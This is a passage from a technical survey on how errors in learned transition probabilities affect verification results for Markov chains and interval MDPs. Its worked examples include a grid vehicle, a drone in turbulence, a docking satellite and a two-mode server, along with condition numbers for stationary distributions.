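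The same equations apply to reachability if r is zero and the target's value is fixed at 1. As the errors approach zero, the identity based on expected visits times local error reduces to these equations.

### Where one more trial helps most

Badings and colleagues calculated two derivatives for each terrain:

| Terrain | True slipping probability | Estimate | Trials | Derivative of expected trip | Change in upper bound per extra trial |
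|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 12 | 16.00 | −2.74 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 36 | 2.93 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 60 | 22.96 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 22 | 8.59 | −0.16 |

The trip length is most sensitive to the slipping probability on terrain 4, where an increase of 0.01 adds about 0.23 steps. But the engineer already has 60 trials there, so one more would change the estimate very little. The trip length is less sensitive to terrain 1, but the estimate there is much less certain. Terrain 1 accounts for 2.67 of the 3.89 steps by which the estimated trip is too long.

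The last column accounts for this uncertainty. Its parameters are the numbers of trials, and each slipping probability has a range instead of a single value. With 90% ranges from Hoeffding's inequality, the margin for terrain 1 is 0.35, so its slipping probability could be as high as 0.85, and each of its four cells could take almost seven steps on average. If every slipping probability is at its upper limit, the expected trip is about 55 steps, half of them on terrain 1. Each limit has at most a 5% chance of being too low, so with four terrains on the route, the 55-step upper bound holds with at least 80% confidence.

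According to the derivative, another trial on terrain 1 will lower the upper bound by 2.74 steps. The actual reduction is 2.35 steps if the observed share of slips stays at one half. Badings and colleagues assume the share does not change, since nobody knows a trial's outcome in advance.

The choice of terrain 1 does not depend on the wide margins from Hoeffding's inequality. An extra trial there still reduces the variance of the estimated trip length about 12 times as much as one on terrain 4 or 5.

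### When an interval model has no derivative

In an interval model, a small change in a parameter can abruptly change which distribution within the ranges is worst. The worst-case reachability probability still changes continuously, but it may have no derivative where the switch occurs.

A tie between next states is one reason the worst-case expected trip length can lack a derivative. Suppose a vehicle goes to B with a probability between 0.3 and 0.5 and otherwise to C, and the expected remaining trip is 10 steps from either. Every allowed probability then gives the same expected trip. If the trip from B becomes one step longer, the worst-case probability of going to B is 0.5, and the expected trip rises by 0.5 steps. If the trip from B becomes one step shorter, the worst-case probability is 0.3, and the expected trip falls by only 0.3 steps. The slope differs on the two sides of the tie,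 so there is no derivative at that point.

Redundant limits are another cause. If two next states have probabilities of at least 0.2 and 0.3, the third can have at most 0.5. Raising an explicit upper limit of 0.5 on the third therefore has no effect, but lowering it rules out some distributions.

Badings and colleagues solve the interval model with a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The solution shows which limits determine the worst distribution in each state. With n possible next states, the distribution is unique and changes smoothly if exactly n − 1 independent limits determine it. The count is n − 1 because the probabilities must also add up to 1. They then treat these limits as equations and differentiate them as before. The derivative exists if the resulting equations have a unique solution.

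### Finding the largest derivatives

Solving a separate set of equations for every parameter is slow when there are thousands. Badings and colleagues therefore use another linear program to find the k largest derivatives. It gives each parameter a weight between 0 and 1, requires the weights to add up to k, and maximises the weighted sum of the derivatives. The best solution gives weight 1 to the k parameters with the largest derivatives and 0 to the others. These are the largest signed values, so an engineer who also cares about large negative derivatives has to run the program again to find the lowest ones.

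They tested the method on larger grids in which the vehicle moves right or down at random and a slip carries it two cells down instead of one:

| Type of model | States | Parameters | Solving the model | All derivatives | Largest derivative | Ten largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | 80,000 | 1,000 | 26 s | 613 s | 49 s | 58 s |
| Exact probabilities | 1,280,000 | 1,000 | 903 s | about 37,000 s | 1,550 s | 1,617 s |
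| Intervals | 5,000 | 921 | 30 s | 25 s | 0.9 s | 1.1 s |
| Intervals | 20,000 | 1,000 | 340 s | 160 s | 3.5 s | 4.1 s |

The 37,000-second figure is extrapolated from ten parameters. For interval models, computing the derivatives adds little time to solving the model. On grids with 80,000 states, the program exceeded the one-hour limit before it reached the derivatives. As a check, Badings and colleagues changed the most influential parameter by 0.001 and recomputed the answer. On the grids, the result agreed with the derivative to within about 0.1%.

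Computing all the derivatives takes less work than the comparison suggests. The expected number of visits to each state from the start is the same for every parameter, so the engineer can solve one additional set of equations for these visits and then get every derivative by multiplication, without a linear program. The same method works for an interval model once the engineer has used the linear program to find the limits that matter.

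### Using derivatives to guide sampling

Badings and colleagues also tested whether derivatives help an engineer who collects data in stages. One test used a grid with 800 states and 100 terrain types, ten of which covered half the cells. The other used a drone model with 4,179 states and 1,053 parameters. Every parameter started with 100 samples. At each stage, the program chose one parameter and took 25 more samples of it in the grid test or 250 more in the drone test.

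The experiments compared four rules for choosing the parameter: the greatest effect on the bound, as measured by the derivative; the widest range; uniform sampling; and expected visits multiplied by the width of the range. In both models, the upper bound approached the true value fastest under the derivative rule, on average over ten repetitions for the grid and five for the drone. Unlike the derivative, the weighting by visits does not account for how much the possible next states differ.

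The experiments assume that the engineer can sample any parameter at will, which is reasonable for a test on a chosen type of ground but not for a rare situation that the engineer cannot reproduce. The bounds are also less certain than the 90% ranges suggest. Each range has its own 10% risk of error, and the program recomputes the ranges after using earlier results to choose samples, a mistake that Kueffner and colleagues found in other work. The tests therefore show that the rule directs sampling effort well, but the final bound would need confidence sequences or fresh data.

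### Condition numbers and second-order corrections

Raising one transition probability always means lowering another. Su and Rosenblum therefore look for the worst small change to a state's whole next-state distribution. Let hⱼ be the rate at which the answer rises when next state j receives more probability. The worst change takes probability from the next state with the lowest rate and gives it to the one with the highest. Since this counts twice in the sum of absolute changes, the condition number is

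κ = ½(largest hⱼ − smallest hⱼ).

State 1 of the three-state chain has 500 expected visits, so the rates are 500 for the exit to the target, 250 for staying and 0 for the other exit. These rates give the κ of 250 mentioned earlier.

Su, Feng and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Perturbation Bounds for Probabilistic Model Checking with Empirically Determined Probability Parameters*, add a second-order term to account for the curvature. They test it on the network-address protocol, this time with 35,000 existing devices and a 0.1 chance of losing a message. The computed probability of an address conflict is 186 in a million. The changes below are also in millionths:

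| Actual chance of losing a message | Actual change in conflict probability | First-order estimate | Second-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.095 | −36.7 | −40.0 | −35.7 |
| 0.099 | −7.86 | −7.99 | −7.82 |
| 0.101 | +8.13 | +7.99 | +8.16 |
| 0.105 | +43.5 | +40.0 | +44.2 |

An engineer can also start from an acceptable error in the result and use the estimates to decide how precisely to measure a parameter. If the conflict probability must stay within ten in a million of the computed value, the largest acceptable error in the chance of losing a message is 0.00125 by the first-order estimate and about 0.00122 by the second-order estimate.

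Su and colleagues can compute the condition number in polynomial time, but computing the second-order term can take time exponential in the number of symbols. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2014) prove in *Perturbation Analysis in Verification of Discrete-Time Markov Chains* that the exact worst case can be computed in polynomial time if each transition or each state has its own error limit. If all states share one limit, the problem is at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots, for which they knew of no polynomial-time method.

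The exact worst case for separate limits can still be too pessimistic when one parameter affects several states. In an example from Jansen and colleagues, a high value of y makes success less likely from one state and more likely from another. If x lies between 0.1 and 0.8 and y between 0.4 and 0.7, the highest success probability is 0.78 when y can differ between the two states, but only 0.63 when it must be the same in both.

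This simplification, called parameter lifting, is still useful because it gives a valid bound over a whole range. Splitting the range into smaller pieces tightens the bound, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. Jansen and colleagues recommend the method for at most about 15 parameters, or for more if the shared parameters have little effect.

### Where derivatives mislead

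A derivative is accurate only for very small changes around the learned model. In the grid world, multiplying each terrain's derivative by the error in its slipping probability suggests that the estimated trip is 5.3 steps too long, but it is actually 3.9 steps too long. Most of the difference comes from terrain 1, where the estimated slipping probability is off by 0.25 and the formula curves strongly.

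The gambler's ruin shows a more dangerous mistake, which is to underestimate the effect of an error. Suppose the learned chance of winning each round is 0.51 and the true chance is 0.50. At 0.51, the derivative of the first player's chance of winning the game is only about 7, so the estimated effect of the 0.01 error is 0.07. The actual effect is 0.48, because the derivative rises to 100 as the chance per round falls to 0.50.

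A derivative can also be zero because of a choice that the engineer later changes. Terrain 3 has no effect on the current route, but it may matter if better data lead the planner to choose another route.

Derivatives cannot predict the effect of changing which transitions have nonzero probability. If the learned chain lacks a transition, no parameter represents it. Even if a parameter does represent it, the reachability probability can jump when that parameter reaches zero. In the two-state machine, the probability of ever failing is 1 for every positive per-step failure probability p, so its derivative there is 0, but it drops to 0 at p = 0.

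For chains with polynomial transition probabilities, Jansen and colleagues note that the reachability probability is lower semi-continuous. At a parameter value where some transitions disappear, it can be lower than at all nearby values, but it cannot jump above them. Omitting very rare transitions can therefore make a system look much safer than it is if the target is a failure, or much worse if the target is successful completion.

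With a limited horizon, the machine fails within H steps with probability 1 − (1 − p)^H, and the derivative with respect to p is

H(1 − p)^(H − 1).

The factor H counts the steps at which the machine could fail. The other factor is the probability that it survives all the remaining steps, since an extra failure changes the outcome only if the machine would otherwise have survived. For p = 0.0001, the derivative rises until the horizon is about 1/p, or 10,000 steps, and then falls:

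| Horizon H | Failure probability | Derivative | Predicted increase if p doubles | Actual increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00995 | 99 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 0.0952 | 905 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| 10,000 | 0.632 | 3,679 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.99995 | 4.5 | 0.00045 | 0.000045 |

At 100,000 steps, almost every machine has failed, so the derivative is small and a slightly higher or lower p makes little difference. But a large error in p can still matter. If the true p is 0.00001, the failure probability is 0.63 instead of 0.99995, a difference of 0.37. Extrapolating from the derivative at the learned value gives a difference of only 0.0004.

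## Interval bounds for a drone and how they widen with the horizon

An interval MDP gives each transition probability a range, so it covers larger errors in all of them at once, while a derivative describes the effect of a very small error in one. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao et al., 2023) uses an interval MDP to steer a drone through turbulence. The controller must get the drone to a goal area within 64 time steps, without hitting an obstacle, with probability at least 0.75.

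### From continuous flight to ranges

The drone's state consists of its position and velocity in three directions. Badings and colleagues divide this six-dimensional space into 25,515 cells and treat each cell as a state of the MDP. One extra absorbing state represents everything outside the cells. Each action aims for the center of one cell and is available only in cells from which the drone could reach that center exactly without wind. A move takes two time steps, so a flight has at most 32 moves.

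The engineer knows the drone's mechanics but not the distribution of the wind, which pushes the drone away from the center it aims for. This displacement does not depend on where the drone started, so one set of wind samples is enough for the whole model. The engineer adds each sample to the center to get a possible landing point, then counts how many points fall in each cell.

Suppose 128 of 3,200 landing points fall in one cell. The estimated probability is 0.04. With a permitted error of 1%, the formula of Badings and colleagues gives a range of about 0.026 to 0.059. The formula is the Clopper–Pearson interval with the permitted error divided by the number of samples. If the engineer fixed the cell's boundaries in advance, this division is unnecessary, and without it the range would be about 0.032 to 0.050.

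### Robust value iteration

Robust value iteration computes the success probability that the agent can guarantee whatever the true probabilities are within the ranges. It works like ordinary value iteration, but an imaginary adversary chooses the transition probabilities after the agent chooses an action. For each action, the calculation has three steps:

1. Give every next state the lowest probability in its range.
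2. Hand out the remaining probability, starting with the next state that has the lowest chance of success and filling each range to its upper limit before going on to the next.
3. Average the next states' chances of success with these probabilities.

The agent then takes the action with the highest average, and the next round uses the new values.

For example, an action might lead to the goal with probability 0.6 to 0.8, to an open cell with probability 0.1 to 0.3, and to an obstacle with probability 0.05 to 0.15. The chance of success from the open cell is 0.6. The lower limits add up to 0.75, which leaves 0.25 to assign. In the worst case, 0.10 of this goes to the obstacle and 0.15 to the open cell, which raises the open cell's probability to 0.25. The chance of success is then 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75. In the best case, 0.20 goes to the goal and 0.05 to the open cell, and the chance of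 success is 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.89.

This step needs little more than sorting the next states, and *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) gives this efficiency as the reason to prefer interval MDPs to more general models of uncertainty.

### A band that widens and then closes

Badings and colleagues describe their guarantees as free of errors that grow with the horizon, which is true of the range for each transition because it is the same at every step. The resulting range for the reachability probability can still widen with the horizon, as a machine with a single uncertain transition shows.

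Suppose the machine fails at each step with a probability between 0.0005 and 0.0015. The probability of failing within H steps is lowest if the adversary always chooses 0.0005 and highest if it always chooses 0.0015, so it lies between 1 − 0.9995^H and 1 − 0.9985^H. The last column of the table shows a second machine, whose failure probability per step lies in an equally wide range, between 0 and 0.001.

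| Horizon H | Failure probability, 0.0005 to 0.0015 per step | Width | Failure probability, 0 to 0.001 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.049 to 0.139 | 0.091 | 0 to 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 0.394 to 0.777 | 0.384 | 0 to 0.632 |
| 10,000 | 0.993 to 1.000 | 0.007 | 0 to 1.000 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

For the first machine, the band at first widens by almost 0.001 per step, in line with the linear bound. It is widest at about 1,100 steps and then closes, because nearly every machine eventually fails at either rate. For the second machine, the adversary can set the failure probability to 0, so the lower end stays at 0 and the band never closes. At 10,000 steps the band is too wide to be informative.

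About 15 failures in 15,000 steps would give roughly the first range with 95% confidence, and about 3,700 steps without a failure would give the second. More failure-free steps lower the upper end of the second range, which narrows the band at any fixed horizon. But over an unlimited horizon, the band remains 0 to 1 no matter how much failure-free data the engineer collects.

One failure in 3,700 steps raises the lower end of the range above zero, to about 0.000007, which makes eventual failure certain for every probability in the range. But the band for failure within 10,000 steps still runs from about 0.07 to 1.000. A range that excludes zero is therefore enough to determine the probability of failure over an unlimited horizon, but it can still be too wide to give a useful answer for a finite one.

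### Stable and unstable intervals

In *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) call an interval MDP stable if every transition either has a lower limit above zero or is impossible. The first machine is stable and the second is unstable. They show that stability determines which verification methods are correct for LTL properties.

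In a stable model, the adversary can change how likely each transition is but not which transitions exist, so the closed sets are the same for every choice of probabilities. As for an ordinary MDP, a program can analyse the graph once to find the states from which the agent can succeed with probability 1. Robust value iteration can then compute the worst-case probability of reaching those states.

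In an unstable model, the adversary can remove transitions during a run and so trap the run in a set of states it could otherwise leave. In an example from Bahmani and colleagues, the agent has two actions. The first leads with probability 1/3 to a state from which success is certain, and otherwise to one from which failure is certain. Under the second, the adversary can keep returning the run to the same state, so the agent may never reach the state of certain success. But a run that returns forever satisfies the property, and always taking the second action succeeds with probability at least 2/3. A program that only maximises the probability of reaching a state of certain success would choose the first action and report 1/3.

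The general method for unstable models is to solve a stochastic game in which the adversary is the second player. The game can be exponentially larger than the interval MDP, because the adversary may have very many extreme distributions to choose from. With the ranges in one example, an action with 21 possible next states has about 3.9 million extreme distributions.

Stability also affects how a program can translate the LTL formula. The usual translation produces an automaton, a machine that follows the run and tracks whether it satisfies the formula. Compact automata let the agent choose some of their moves. These choices only need to work in every ordinary MDP if the model is stable, but if it is unstable they must also work against an opponent who reacts to them. Automata that meet this stricter condition can be much larger.

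Bahmani and colleagues tested their two methods on coarser versions of the drone model, with 787 to 2,430 states and 0.52 to 14.9 million transitions, after checking that each version was stable. The first method is a variant of robust value iteration. The second fixes the adversary's choices, solves the resulting MDP, updates the choices and repeats. On a model with 1,600 states, the second method settled after about five rounds, but each round takes more work than a round of the first, so the total running times were similar.

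### How the drone model excludes zero

Bahmani and colleagues write that models learned in reinforcement learning are naturally stable, because every observed transition gets a positive probability. This argument does not cover transitions that are possible but do not appear in the data.

In the drone model, a cell without any landing points gets a probability of exactly zero. With 3,200 samples and a permitted error of 1%, the formula of Badings and colleagues only justifies an upper limit of 0.0042 for such a cell. Suppose the cell contains an obstacle that the drone risks hitting on each move. At 0.0042 per move, the chance of a crash is 12.5% over 32 moves and 98% if the drone hovers near the obstacle for 1,000 moves, whereas the learned model gives a chance of zero in both cases.

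A small sample can miss many transitions. The model had 9.5 million transitions with 25 samples and 24.0 million with 12,800, so the 25-sample model treated more than half of the transitions in the larger model as impossible. The last doubling of the sample size added only about 11,000 transitions, which suggests that those still missing are rare.

Badings and colleagues also tested the method on a satellite docking with another. Its disturbance follows a normal distribution, so every one of the 158,125 cells has a positive probability after every action. But 3,200 samples can land in at most 3,200 cells. The learned ranges therefore cannot contain all the true probabilities, although according to the theorem they should with 95% confidence. Most of the missing probabilities are tiny and have little effect over the satellite's eight moves, but they could change the answer completely over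 an unlimited horizon.

Keeping an upper limit of 0.0042 for every empty cell would avoid the false zeros but make the model useless. There are more than 20,000 empty cells, so the adversary could assign almost all the spare probability to the worst of them. One remedy is to limit combinations of next states as well as single ones. *DARSY* (2026), a tool that learns interval models from data, supports models with a second layer of limits on the transition probabilities.

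Other methods rely on assumptions to get stable intervals. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) learn an interval MDP from a fixed data set and use it to block actions whose worst-case chance of staying safe is too low. They assume that the engineer knows which transitions exist and keep every lower limit at or above a small positive number. The method of He and Parker similarly uses a floor of 0.00001.

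When the margin of error exceeds the estimate, the floor alone determines the lower bound. If a machine fails 10 times in 10,000 steps, the estimated failure probability is 0.001 and Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.014, so the lower limit is the floor. With a floor of 0.00001, the machine fails within 10,000 steps with probability at least 0.095, and over an unlimited horizon it fails with certainty. The floor is valid only if the true probability is at least that high, which is the p_min assumption.

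### Dividing the permitted error among many transitions

In a model with millions of transitions, each with a 99% range, some of the ranges will probably be wrong. The usual solution is to divide the permitted chance of error among all the ranges. If each of 1,000 ranges has a 0.005% chance of being wrong, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 5%.

Badings and colleagues' theorem allows for up to 25,515 × 25,516 different ranges in the drone model, or about 651 million. A permitted error of 1% for each adds up to far more than 100%, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the drone model as a whole. But they divided the permitted error among the ranges for the satellite model. A regular grid has many identical ranges, which left about 6.4 million different ones, each with a permitted error of 0.0000008%.

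Such a strict requirement widens the ranges less than one might expect, because with Hoeffding's inequality, which Galesloot and colleagues use, the width of a range grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of ranges. Dividing the 5% error probability among 651 million ranges makes each about 2.5 times as wide as a single 95% range, and 6.5 times as many samples restore the original width. The effect is larger for rare transitions. If a transition never occurs in the data, its upper limit grows with the logarithm itself, so it becomes about 6.5 times as high.

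The drone's engineer must also divide the permitted error among repeated tests. The engineer starts with 25 samples and doubles the number until the guarantee reaches 0.75 or the sample reaches 12,800. This gives up to ten chances to accept a wrong model, a version of the mistake Kueffner and colleagues found in other work.

### Separate worst cases for a shared cause

As in parameter lifting, the bounds are also looser when the adversary chooses separately in states that share a parameter. The drone's chance of landing in a given cell depends only on the wind and the center it aims for, so it is the same from every cell where that action is available. Badings and colleagues use this to compute fewer ranges. But robust value iteration still lets the adversary choose from the range separately in each state, because the calculation would otherwise be intractable.

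The effect can be large on a long route. Suppose the wind pushes a drone off course with probability 0.04 per move. It pushes east with probability e and west with probability 0.04 − e, and the data show only that e lies between 0.01 and 0.03. The route passes 25 obstacles on the east side and 25 on the west side, one per move, and any push towards an obstacle causes a crash. The drone survives with probability

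(1 − e)^25 × (0.96 + e)^25.

A higher e makes the eastern obstacles more dangerous and the western ones less so. The two effects nearly cancel, so the crash probability stays between 0.636 and 0.637 for every allowed e. An adversary who can choose e separately for each move makes the wind blow towards each obstacle with probability 0.03, which raises the crash probability to 0.782. The most favorable separate choices lower it to 0.395. Allowing separate choices therefore gives a band 0.387 wide, although the true range is only about 0.001 wide. With only one obstacle on each side, the band would be about 0.04 wide.

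Many interval models also let the adversary choose the transition probabilities again on every visit to a state, as Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025) do in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*. Over an unlimited horizon, this does not change the reachability bound, because one fixed choice per state and action already gives the worst case. Over a limited horizon, it can widen the band, because the worst choice may depend on how many steps remain.

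### How quickly learned bounds tighten

According to *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, earlier methods for computing guarantees of this kind would have taken longer than the age of the universe, even for systems with a handful of states. The paper's own method, published in 2019, often gave reasonably precise results within minutes. The count-based intervals that Meggendorfer and colleagues recommend narrow the ranges further.

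The clearest figures on how the bounds tighten come from a docking problem with eight time steps, in which Badings and colleagues compared the guaranteed probability of success with the share of simulated runs that succeeded:

| Wind or noise samples | Guaranteed, normal noise | Simulated, normal noise | Guaranteed, tenfold noise | Simulated, tenfold noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
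| 100 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 1,600 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

A sampling error usually falls by a factor of eight when the sample grows 64-fold, but here the gap between guarantee and simulation fell by a factor of 28 with normal noise and 13 with tenfold noise. The ranges are especially loose when counts are very small. For example, if one of 25 samples lands in a cell and the permitted error is 1%, the estimate is 0.04 but the lower limit is only 0.000008.

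In the drone test, the guaranteed success probability first reached 0.75 with 3,200 samples. Badings and colleagues also built an ordinary MDP from the observed frequencies, without ranges. In strong turbulence, this MDP predicted much higher success probabilities than its controllers achieved in 10,000 simulated flights, while the interval model's guarantees stayed below the simulated results. An optimal policy for a single learned model tends to favor actions whose estimates are too optimistic, and the ranges guard against this.

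For the satellite, the guaranteed probability of success was 0.56, compared with 0.74 in simulation. The gap of 0.18 comes from the width of the ranges, the division of the permitted error, the adversary's separate choices and the merging of states with similar chances of success. Badings and colleagues merged these states to save memory, and each merged state gets the lowest value among its members.

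In a test with a heating system that has to bring a room to a set temperature, the guaranteed probability rose with the horizon and was almost the same with 16 steps as with no limit. The room reaches its target quickly, so the adversary has few steps in which to act.

### When the dynamics are unknown too

The drone example assumes that the engineer knows exactly how the drone responds to its controls. Nazeri and colleagues drop this assumption and learn from records that each contain a state, a control input and the next state. They require only a Lipschitz constant, which limits how far apart the next states can be when the system starts from two nearby states under the same disturbance.

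Each record shows where the system went from one point in a cell. Together with the Lipschitz constant, this gives a box that contains the next state for every other starting point in the cell. A box that lies entirely inside another cell counts towards the lower limit for that transition, and a box that merely touches the cell counts towards the upper limit.

The test case is a car that must reach a goal in a small maze, with no time limit. The model has 144 states and 8,199 transitions, and building it took 200 million samples and about 72 minutes. Nearby cars stay the same distance apart after a move, so with one box per cell, each box is at least as wide as the cell and practically never fits inside another cell. The lower limits were therefore zero, which made the guarantees useless. Splitting each cell into nine pieces for the calculation gave useful guarantees, because the boxes were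 then between one third and two thirds as wide as a cell.

Each range had a permitted error of 5% divided by 10,000, which covers the 8,199 transitions. But the program also uses the data to choose the best of 121 control inputs for every piece of every cell, and the 5% does not account for this selection. Accounting for it would take about 50% more samples.

The finished model also leaves out many transitions. An action leads on average to only about ten of the 145 possible next states (including the one outside the maze), so the program evidently drops any state that no box touched. With about 1,300 samples for each piece and input, the formula allows a transition that was never observed to have a probability of about 0.01. Over an unlimited horizon, an unobserved transition into a wall could matter even if its true probability were far lower, unless the car reaches the goal quickly.

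A finer grid makes the boxes smaller but spreads the data over more cells and increases the number of transitions. Methods from 2026, such as the one in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, try to reduce these problems by storing the ranges for each state variable separately instead of for every combination of variables.

The number of dimensions also limits how quickly more data can help. Zhang and Soudjani (2025), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, estimate the distribution of the next state by smoothing over nearby observations, and they estimate the Lipschitz constant from the data as well. With n samples in d dimensions, they prove that the error in the transition probabilities shrinks in proportion to

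n^(−1/(3 + d)).

Halving the error therefore takes 32 times as much data in two dimensions and 512 times as much in six, the number of dimensions in the drone's state. When the engineer knows the dynamics and only has to count where the wind carries the drone, halving the error takes about four times as much data in either case.

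## Mixing in a system that switches between two modes

In a system that runs forever, the effect of a modelling error can stay limited because the influence of earlier states gradually fades. Suppose that at each step a server switches from normal to overloaded mode with probability a, and from overloaded to normal with probability b. In the long run, the switches in the two directions balance, so the server is overloaded for a fraction a/(a + b) of the time.

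If a and b are both 0.1, the share is 1/2, and an error of 10^-6 in a raises it by only about 2.5 × 10^-6. If both are 10^-6, the same error doubles a and raises the share from 1/2 to 2/3.

### How quickly the error levels off

A chain mixes if the distribution of its state after many steps hardly depends on where it started. The distribution it approaches is the stationary distribution, which stays the same after another step. The mixing time is usually defined as the number of steps until the total variation distance from the stationary distribution is at most 1/4 for every starting state. It is 4 steps for the fast-switching server and about 347,000 for the slow one.

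The contraction coefficient κ of a chain is the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions of any two states. The smaller κ is, the less the next state depends on the current one. The server will be overloaded at the next step with probability a if it is normal now and 1 − b if it is overloaded now, so κ is 1 − a − b. This is 0.8 for the fast server and 0.999998 for the slow one. Seneta's *Markov and the Creation of Markov Chains* traces the coefficient to Markov's first paper on such chains, in 1906.

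If two distributions over the current state differ by d, their successors after one step of the same chain differ by at most κd. Now let d_t be the distance between the true and learned distributions after t steps. In the next step the old difference shrinks by at least the factor κ, and the model's error adds at most δ:

d_{t+1} ≤ κd_t + δ.

Both chains start in the same state, so d_0 = 0. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives

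d_t ≤ δ(1 + κ + κ² + … + κ^(t−1)) ≤ δ/(1 − κ).

The last bound does not depend on the horizon. Rudolf, Smith and Quiroz (2024) prove a more general version in *Perturbations of Markov Chains* that can also account for the distance between states. They point out that the two chains can exchange roles, so an engineer can use the κ of the learned chain. The two chains may also have different supports. According to *Second-order perturbation bounds for Gibbs samplers under strong spatial mixing* (2026), classical bounds on the stationary error generally multiply the worst one-step error by a measure of the mixing time.

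With an error of 10^-6 in a, and a server that starts in the normal mode, the probability of being overloaded after t steps is wrong by the following amounts:

| Steps t | Error, fast server | Bound | Error, slow server | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000029 | 0.0000045 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000025 | 0.000005 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000025 | 0.000005 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
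| 10,000,000 | 0.0000025 | 0.000005 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

The slow server's error is larger at a million steps than in the long run because the learned chain approaches its own long-run share sooner than the true chain does. If b is also too low by 10^-6, the long-run errors equal their bounds, because a + b stays the same and the share changes by δ/(a + b) = δ/(1 − κ).

In larger models κ is often 1, which makes the bound infinite. In the nine-component repair system, for example, the states with no failures and with nine failures have no next state in common. The remedy is to compare distributions after s steps instead of one. If κ_s is the contraction coefficient over s steps, the error is at most sδ/(1 − κ_s). The proof divides the steps into blocks, as Bazille and colleagues do for their conditioning bound. In *Ergodicity Coefficient and Perturbation Bounds for Continuous-Time Markov Chains*,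 Mitrophanov (2005) proves the corresponding result for systems that can change state at any moment.

Much weaker bounds are still in use. Mitrophanov (2024) wrote *The Arsenal of Perturbation Bounds for Finite Continuous-Time Markov Chains* partly in response to recent work that applied Gronwall's inequality, a general tool for differential equations, to Markov chains. The resulting bound grows exponentially with time. A simple argument gives a bound that grows only linearly for any chain, and if the chain has a unique stationary distribution, there is a bound that doesn't grow with time.

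### Schweitzer's formula and the condition numbers

In 1968 Schweitzer found an exact formula for the error in the stationary distribution. Write the true and learned stationary distributions as rows π and π̂, and the two matrices of transition probabilities as P and P̂. Then

π̂ − π = π̂(P̂ − P)Z, where Z = (I − P + 1π)^(-1)

and 1π is a matrix in which every row is π.

This formula corresponds to the one based on expected visits and local error. In a chain without absorbing states, the expected number of visits to every state is infinite, so Z instead gives how many more visits each starting state produces than the long-run share implies. For the server, starting in the overloaded mode instead of the normal one adds 1/(a + b) overloaded steps in total, which is 5 for the fast server and 500,000 for the slow one. The slow server's learned chain spends a third of its time in the normal mode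 and misplaces a probability of 10^-6 on each of those steps, so the error is 1/3 × 10^-6 × 500,000 = 1/6, as before.

*Markov matrix perturbations to optimize dynamical and entropy functionals* (2025) derives a first-order version for a finite number of steps, which approaches the stationary version as the number of steps grows.

A condition number summarises Z in a single figure, which is multiplied by δ to bound the error. *On Optimal Condition Numbers For Markov Chains* (Kirkland, Neumann and Sze, 2008) compares eight. Several use the group inverse of I − P, which equals Z − 1π. Subtracting 1π doesn't affect Schweitzer's formula, because the errors in each row of P̂ add up to zero. The table shows five of the eight, converted to multiples of δ. The last column is for a chain that cycles through three states in a fixed order.

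| Proposed by | Condition number | Fast server | Slow server | Three-state cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schweitzer | Largest sum of absolute values in a row of Z | 5 | 500,000 | 1 |
| Meyer | The same for the group inverse | 5 | 500,000 | 2/3 |
| Seneta | 1/(1 − κ) | 5 | 500,000 | infinite |
| Seneta | Half the largest absolute difference between two rows of the group inverse | 5 | 500,000 | 2/3 |
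| Cho and Meyer | Largest ratio of the mean time to reach a state to the mean time to return to it | 5 | 500,000 | 2/3 |

The Cho–Meyer number bounds the error in each state's share separately, and the others bound the total variation distance. Kirkland and colleagues prove that the fourth number in the table is the smallest possible for total variation distance, and that it is at least (n − 1)/n for a chain with n states. The three-state cycle reaches this minimum of 2/3, so it is as insensitive as a three-state chain can be.

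The cycle also shows that accurate long-run shares do not guarantee an accurate forecast for a particular time. Suppose the learned chain pauses with probability 0.0001 at each step. It still spends a third of its time in each state, so the long-run shares are exactly right. But after 100,000 steps it has paused about ten times and could be almost equally likely to be in any of the three states, whereas the true chain is certain to be in one particular state. The true chain's starting state determines its state at every later step, so timing errors accumulate.

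Seneta's first number is often the easiest to compute, because it needs only the transition probabilities. *Perturbation of the Stationary Distribution Measured by Ergodicity Coefficients* (Seneta, 1988) includes an eight-state model from radiochemistry with κ = 0.912, so the error in its stationary distribution is at most about 11δ.

An engineer who knows only which transitions are possible can sometimes tell whether a model could be badly conditioned. Kirkland (2004), in *A Combinatorial Approach to the Conditioning of a Single Entry*, explains that the condition number can be arbitrarily large exactly when the chain contains two loops with no state in common. Staying in a state counts as a loop, so the server has one in each mode. The share of time spent in a state outside both loops can still be insensitive to small errors. In Kirkland's example, a run passes through two loops in turn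 and then through a fifth state before starting again. The fifth state's share of time is never wrong by more than δ, however slowly the run leaves the loops.

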